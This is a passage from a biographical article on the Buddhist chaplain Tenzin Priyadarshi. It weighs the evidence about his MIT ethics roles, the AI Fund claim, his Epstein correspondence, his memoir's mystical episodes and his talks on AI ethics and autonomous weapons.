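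Priyadarshi's part in this is harder to establish. The Council's list of members gives his title as "Director, Ethics Initiative", and MIT Media Lab's *Council on Extended Intelligence* includes him among the people from the Lab who took part. The Council started with about 50 members, and its list later grew to more than 80, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and another cleric, Salobir. The Council credits the report to its project teams and members in general. Priyadarshi's membership shows that he supported its aims and was part of this network, but it is not enough to credit him with any particular proposal.

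### The AI Fund

An author biography on the website Lex Books calls Priyadarshi "a co-founder" of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund.

The AI Fund launched in January 2017 with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. Its academic anchors were the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the two anchors received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million awarded in the first round of grants, to work on media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles.

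MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* does not mention Priyadarshi. The announcement quotes Ito and two other researchers at the Lab, Iyad Rahwan and Cynthia Breazeal, and names Tegmark and the computer scientist Daniela Rus as prospective advisers. Rahwan includes "faith leaders" among the people who should help keep AI systems under society's control. If the monk who ran the Lab's ethics programme had been one of the founders, the announcement would have been an obvious place to mention him.

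How the AI Fund was run does not support the claim either. Its board was to consist of leaders from each foundation and institution involved, which for the Media Lab most likely means Ito. The Council on Extended Intelligence lists Natalie Saltiel as the AI Fund's programme manager and Priyadarshi as director of the Ethics Initiative.

The strongest evidence comes from his other biographies. Long Now published one with his talk, a year after the AI Fund launched. The Berkman Klein Center, the fund's other anchor, also has a profile of him and had good reason to mention a founder's role. Both list his posts and fellowships, even a "Tribeca Disruptive Fellow" award, but neither mentions the fund. The Lex Books biography refers to more than two decades of teaching at MIT, so it must have been written several years later.

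He may still have had some part in it. He was running an ethics programme from Ito's office when the AI Fund was being planned, and Omidyar, whose philanthropic network helped pay for it, had recommended him to Ito. If he took part in the early conversations, he might reasonably feel like a co-founder. But the evidence shows only that he directed a separate programme, with a similar name, at one of the AI Fund's two anchor institutions.

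### The end of the Initiative

Ito resigned in September 2019 over donations from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution. Epstein was arrested again in July 2019 on charges of trafficking minors for sex and died in custody a month later. The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) reports that he gave MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017.

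On 6 September 2019 The New Yorker published an article about the Media Lab's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein. The next day MIT's president, Reif, in *Letter regarding action on the Media Lab*, called the article's allegations "deeply disturbing" and announced an independent investigation. Ito (2026) writes that senior leaders at MIT had approved Epstein's donations on condition that they be anonymous, fairly small and unrestricted. He also writes that he stepped down because he thought it best for MIT and its students.

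The Ethics Initiative ended the same year. According to a note on the Lab's page, the Initiative's work "is being continued through" the Center, but the note gives no date or reason. The timing alone does not show that Ito's departure was the cause.

### The Epstein documents

In January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents on Epstein. The Tech's *MIT Buddhist Chaplain Tenzin Priyadarshi corresponded with Jeffrey Epstein about donations*, published the next month, reports that Ito recommended Priyadarshi to Epstein in May 2015 and that the three met at the Media Lab in March 2016.

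In 2017 Education Advance, a nonprofit funded mainly by Epstein, gave $50,000 to the Prajnopaya Institute for a proposed retreat centre in Massachusetts. That November Priyadarshi emailed Epstein about a house for sale in Concord. Prajnopaya spent the donation on legal and logistical costs for a different property, which it did not pursue. MIT's 2020 review, by the law firm Goodwin Procter, does not mention the meeting or the donation.

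Priyadarshi did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Linda Krause, another Buddhist chaplain at MIT, denied that he had "solicited any funding from Epstein", but The Tech says the emails contradict this denial. She also said that Prajnopaya returned the full amount in 2019, after learning that the money came from Epstein. The article cites no record of the repayment. An MIT spokesperson said that the Prajnopaya Institute is not part of MIT and that Priyadarshi is not an MIT employee.

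Ito had told Epstein that Priyadarshi could "get the Dalai Lama". In its *Press Statement February 8, 2026* (2026), the Office of His Holiness the Dalai Lama denies that the Dalai Lama ever met Epstein or authorised anyone to meet Epstein on his behalf. In Phayul's *The Epstein Files*, five Tibetan researchers who read all the files mentioning the Dalai Lama found no sign of any contact.

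## The memoir and his work since 2020

Spiegel & Grau, an imprint of Random House, published Priyadarshi's memoir, *Running Toward Mystery*, in hardcover on 7 April 2020, a few months after the Ethics Initiative ended. The paperback followed on 22 June 2021. Priyadarshi reads the audiobook, which lasts about eight and a half hours. He and Houshmand had endorsements from well outside Buddhist circles, including from the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee, the psychologist Adam Grant, and Reid Hoffman, who had helped pay for the AI Fund.

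Zara Houshmand, his co-author, translates Persian literature. According to Tricycle, she is a former publications director of the Mind & Life Institute and has edited many books of dialogue between Buddhists and scientists. That experience was useful for this book because its hardest passages concern events that most scientists would call impossible.

### Teachers and doubt

The memoir contains little about how a monk came to run ethics programmes at a technical university. Linda Heuman, Tricycle's reviewer, writes that his career is "sidelined" in favour of his contemplative life. Open Magazine's reviewer disagrees, and thinks the book centres on applying spiritual ethics to policymaking and justice. Heuman's description fits the book's episodes better, but she also reads the book as a reply to the relatives who had asked why he should be a monk when he could make a difference in the world.

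Much of the reply is about teachers. Publishers Weekly warns that the book's lack of explicit teachings or meditation instructions may put some readers off. Priyadarshi instead describes what he learned from being near particular people. He advises students to watch a teacher closely, because the teacher's behaviour is "Torah to be read". This helps explain his long, mostly silent visits to Drubwang Rinpoche, since a student can learn from the conduct of a teacher who hardly speaks.

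The danger is that someone who studies a teacher's every act as scripture will stop judging it. Priyadarshi answers that people may question scripture too. "Doubt is not heresy," he writes, pointing out that the sutras begin with the words "Thus have I heard", which he thinks leave room for other interpretations. Buddhists have traditionally taken the phrase as a guarantee from Ananda, the Buddha's attendant, that he heard the teaching in person. But even on that reading, a sutra is one man's report and could be mistaken.

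His own most serious doubt came after the murder of Nabatame, the monk who had welcomed him at Rajgir, when he questioned the value of "drumming and chanting". According to Open Magazine, the murder happened four years after Priyadarshi ran away to Nepal as a teenager. He still shared the order's goal of peace and did not give up its methods altogether. The Menla retreat centre's biography lists him as founding director of World Peace Pagodas in New Delhi and Sarnath, monuments like those Fujii built.

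### The altar in flames

One night Priyadarshi opened a door a crack and looked into the room where his teacher was practising. The altar was on fire, and the teacher was sitting cross-legged in a blaze of light. A moment later the fire was gone and the teacher sat as though nothing had happened. The next morning the teacher acknowledged that they had both seen it.

Priyadarshi uses the incident to criticise modern Buddhists for "cherry-picking", or keeping only the parts of the tradition that suit a scientific worldview. He says he does not want to bend the laws of physics. He starts from the Buddhist idea that everyday reality is less solid than it appears and that people help construct it. He thinks quantum physics and the biology of perception support this idea. He suggests that if the world is partly a construction, it may also be "malleable in ways that surprise us". He calls this view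 of what exists and how it exists a "less-than-solid ontology", and cites Chandrakirti, a seventh-century Indian Buddhist philosopher.

Heuman considers this idea crucial to the whole book and wishes he had developed it further. It is so easy to miss, she writes, that she got to the end and wondered why the last three chapters were there.

Her complaint is fair, and the argument is weakest at its final step. The brain does construct much of what people see, but that is also a good reason to think a startled student at night might see a fire that was not there. Quantum physics supports the argument even less. In the standard theory, a detector can make a measurement with nobody watching, and no observer can change the odds of a result by wanting a different one. Chandrakirti denied that things have a fixed nature of their own, but he accepted the ordinary account of them for everyday purposes.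 By his reasoning, a burning altar and an unburnt one both lack a fixed nature, so his philosophy cannot settle which was in the room.

The teacher's remark the next morning is better evidence, since it would make the teacher a second witness to the fire, but Priyadarshi is the only source for both the remark and the fire.

Priyadarshi's memoir can show what he believes he saw and what he did about it, but not what caused the visions. He acted on them by leaving school at ten and later taking vows that his family had opposed. He published the book 35 years after the first vision, and people's memories change as they retell them. A boy who had found the rocky peak from his dreams would also tend to remember the images that matched it and forget those that did not.

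### Keating, Tutu and the Arhuaco

In the final chapters, Priyadarshi meets two religious leaders from outside Buddhism. They are Thomas Keating, a Trappist monk who founded Centering Prayer, a Christian form of silent prayer, and Desmond Tutu, whose work on reconciliation after apartheid moved him. Heuman eventually decided that these two meetings prepare the reader for a third, with people whose view of the world is even further from Priyadarshi's.

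Priyadarshi was in Bogotá to speak at the Universidad del Rosario when messengers reached him from the Arhuaco, an indigenous people of the mountains of northern Colombia. They invited him to visit because of a 300-year-old prophecy that he would come. He flew with them to Valledupar, drove into the mountains and hiked to a sacred hilltop, with a dean and a few academics from the university. The elders told him that they had intercepted a message from nature warning of environmental disaster. One explained that the mountains were their mother, who had provided for them, and that they had to look after her in return. Priyadarshi writes that he and this elder understood each other "immediately and instantaneously", before the translators had caught up. He later told the story at a conference on climate change and ethics, where he gave the Dalai Lama a present from the Arhuaco, a piece of agave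 fibre with a single knot.

This event had more independent witnesses than any other strange event in the book. The academics could confirm the invitation, the climb and the warning. They could hardly confirm what two men had understood before anyone translated it, unless somebody had asked each of them separately. In Open Magazine's summary, the elders advise that love of the earth is a more workable motive than fear of the climate crisis. Their advice does not depend on the prophecy or on what the two men understood, so someone who believes none of the rest can still take it seriously.

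The reviews were all favourable. Kirkus Reviews called the book "wise and searching", and Publishers Weekly found it "deeply moving". None of the reviewers tried to check the story against other sources. Heuman, who counts herself among the "mystically challenged", discussed whether Priyadarshi should have told it. Western Buddhists rarely speak about such experiences, because this can feed pride and attachment. She accepts those reasons but thinks the silence has a drawback, since it lets everyone keep assuming that these things never happen.

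Priyadarshi's next book, *Solivagant: Tales of Solitude and Wonderment* (September 2024), is a collection of his photographs. "Solivagant" is a rare English word for someone who wanders alone. The King of Bhutan wrote the foreword, and the Sultan of Selangor, in Malaysia, wrote the afterword. There were exhibitions in Singapore and Hanoi.

### His posts in 2026

Many biographies still call Priyadarshi director of the Ethics Initiative. Kirkus Reviews used the title in 2020, when the programme had already ended, and the Long Now Foundation's profile has never dropped it. The MIT Media Lab itself lists him as a past member. These are the posts for which there is recent evidence:

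- Buddhist chaplain at MIT. In April 2026 MIT's staff page listed him as a chaplain in the Office of Religious, Spiritual, and Ethical Life, and in June MIT's Buddhist Students Club still named him as the Buddhist chaplain.
- President and chief executive of the Center. He appears under this title among the speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Religion and Foreign Policy Workshop* (2026), held in May.
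- Visiting professor at the International College of Innovation in Taipei. National Chengchi University, to which the college belongs, had him on its faculty list in May 2025.
- Senior fellow at the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), also in Taiwan. His own website gave this post in January 2026.

The Taiwanese government's National Science and Technology Council set up DSET in October 2023 to study how emerging technologies affect democracy, according to Focus Taiwan's *National-level research institute on democracy, technology launched* (2023). The fellowship is the least certain of the four posts, because the evidence for it comes from Priyadarshi himself.

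His biography on iMonk also calls him a "Visiting Professor and Principal Researcher" at both National Chengchi University in Taiwan and the Chiba Institute of Technology in Japan, where Joi Ito became president in 2023. National Chengchi lists him only as a visiting professor.

There is no sign that he lost any position after The Tech reported on his correspondence with Epstein in February 2026. He was still head of the Center three months later and still chaplain a month after that.

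The website's biography has the same misleading sentence about Harvard as the Elevate Prize's biography and MIT's staff page. The confusion about his degrees therefore probably spread from a text that he or his office supplied. National Chengchi University does not repeat the mistake.

### Ethics at the design stage

Since leaving the Media Lab, Priyadarshi has given his views on AI mainly in talks and interviews. The Center at MIT's *Press Room* lists two podcasts in which he explains them at some length. Kerry Mackereth and Eleanor Drage interviewed him on their podcast, The Good Robot, in 2021. The other podcast, from March 2022, is in the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*.

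In both he objects to companies that leave ethics to a compliance team and try to make amends if something goes wrong after release. He thinks this is a bad approach for software that millions of people may soon use, because the damage grows as fast as the product and the company may not be able to undo it. He wants people other than engineers and marketing psychologists involved while the design can still change, to point out social as well as legal risks. This is the practical side of "ethics as optimization", the idea he presented in 2018.

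Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh who appeared later in the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's series, agrees that ethics belongs in design but says it is not enough, because nobody can always predict what a system will do once people start using it. Her point limits Priyadarshi's proposal but doesn't refute it, since some harms are foreseeable. As evidence, he told the podcast that during his fellowship at Stanford he asked a room of technology leaders which of their current products they would be completely comfortable letting their own children or grandchildren use. "There wasn't a single product in the room," he said. He did not name the people or companies, so the story is only an anecdote, but if it is accurate, the leaders already had doubts before release.

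Priyadarshi is wary of metrics, although optimising for kindness or trust would seem to call for them. He told The Good Robot that he had nothing against data, but worried that people who insist on numbers end up working only on what they can count and leave happiness and civic trust to chance. He would also use stories and other qualitative evidence. That is sensible, but an algorithm cannot optimise for a story, so the method still depends on someone to judge what the story shows and change the design accordingly.

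Priyadarshi said that an AI system does not get angry or distressed, so in some situations it may well be more objective than a person. But a judge can forgive someone and give them a second chance despite their record, and he was not sure that a system built for efficiency and trained on historical data could do the same. He also expected officials and bank staff to use the software as an excuse, telling people that they would like to help but the computer had decided.

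His favourite example, used in both interviews, is a self-driving car that must swerve into one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. He says most people in Western countries would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, while people in Asian countries would hit the other, who was breaking the rules. He cites his work with car companies for this contrast, but no survey. The case is still hard for programmers, because a car that always hit the better-protected rider would make wearing a helmet more dangerous.

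When the Notre Dame interviewer asked for a Buddhist view, Priyadarshi said that one should respect a life for its potential, not for what the person has done. This principle counts against punishing the rider without the helmet. Its bearing is less clear on another case he had just raised, a proposal that cars should spare the young before the old, which he considered biased. If potential means the years someone has left, the principle supports the proposal. He may have meant a potential that everyone has equally, such as the capacity for awakening, but then the principle doesn't help decide whom the car should spare.

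He made a stronger argument about autonomous weapons. Governments hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die. A country that could send robots instead would lose that reason for restraint, especially against an enemy without robots, and would find it easier to forget the civilians on the other side. He acknowledged that some people expect such weapons to deter war. His argument does not depend on a Buddhist premise, and it would apply even to robots that never hit the wrong target.

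### Taipei, Denver and New York

Priyadarshi was more hopeful in a talk to students in Taipei on 1 March 2024. National Chengchi University's *Tenzin Priyadarshi Delivers Insightful Speech on ‘Humans and Techno-Utopia’* (2024) reports that he traced the search for utopia through technology from the discovery of fire to AI. He thought AI could narrow gaps in education, but pointed out that its progress is uneven across countries, with Taiwan well ahead of many others.

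Around the beginning of October 2025 he spoke with Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, at the city's DenAI Summit (Nugent, 2025, *DenAI Summit*). Priyadarshi said that governments are often 10 to 15 years behind technology and that cities can end up as mere consumers of it. He urged city leaders to ask how a system would benefit their residents and to involve them in designing it. He called lack of empathy "a public health issue". He also advised against long surveys, and said he liked to tease friends in Bhutan, the home of Gross National Happiness, that anyone who has to answer 200 questions is already less happy by question 20.

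People have since linked the phrase "AI civic preparedness" to this talk. Nugent does not report it, so it may come from another occasion, but Priyadarshi made a similar point in Denver. His example was social media, where people found it easy to ignore early warnings about young people's mental health. He described someone who posts photographs, checks every ten minutes for approval and begins to doubt themselves when none comes.

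This fits awkwardly with his recommendation of AI systems for their real-time feedback, which would let a city quickly learn what people like and where they are divided. Social media companies also collect quick reactions and adjust to them, which led to the behaviour he had just described. A city that relied on such feedback would hear mostly from the people who respond fastest, who may not be the ones who most need its services.

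In May 2026 he was on a panel about faith, ethics and AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, with Kat Duffy of the Council and Jennifer Louie of the United Nations Development Program. According to a second-hand account, someone asked him about a proposal by an AI company's founder and a leading designer for a device to help young people addicted to social media. He asked in reply how people would react if the head of a drug cartel offered to run an addiction programme for the young and wanted the government to adopt it. The Council's programme lists him on the panel, but the exact words of the exchange are uncertain.

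The comparison best fits a company that profits from the habit it offers to cure. It is less fair to a founder whose company never ran a social network, though such a founder may still profit from selling the device. In the same account, Priyadarshi says he has not given up hope that technology leaders can change, but has yet to see them try to change their companies' culture or incentives.
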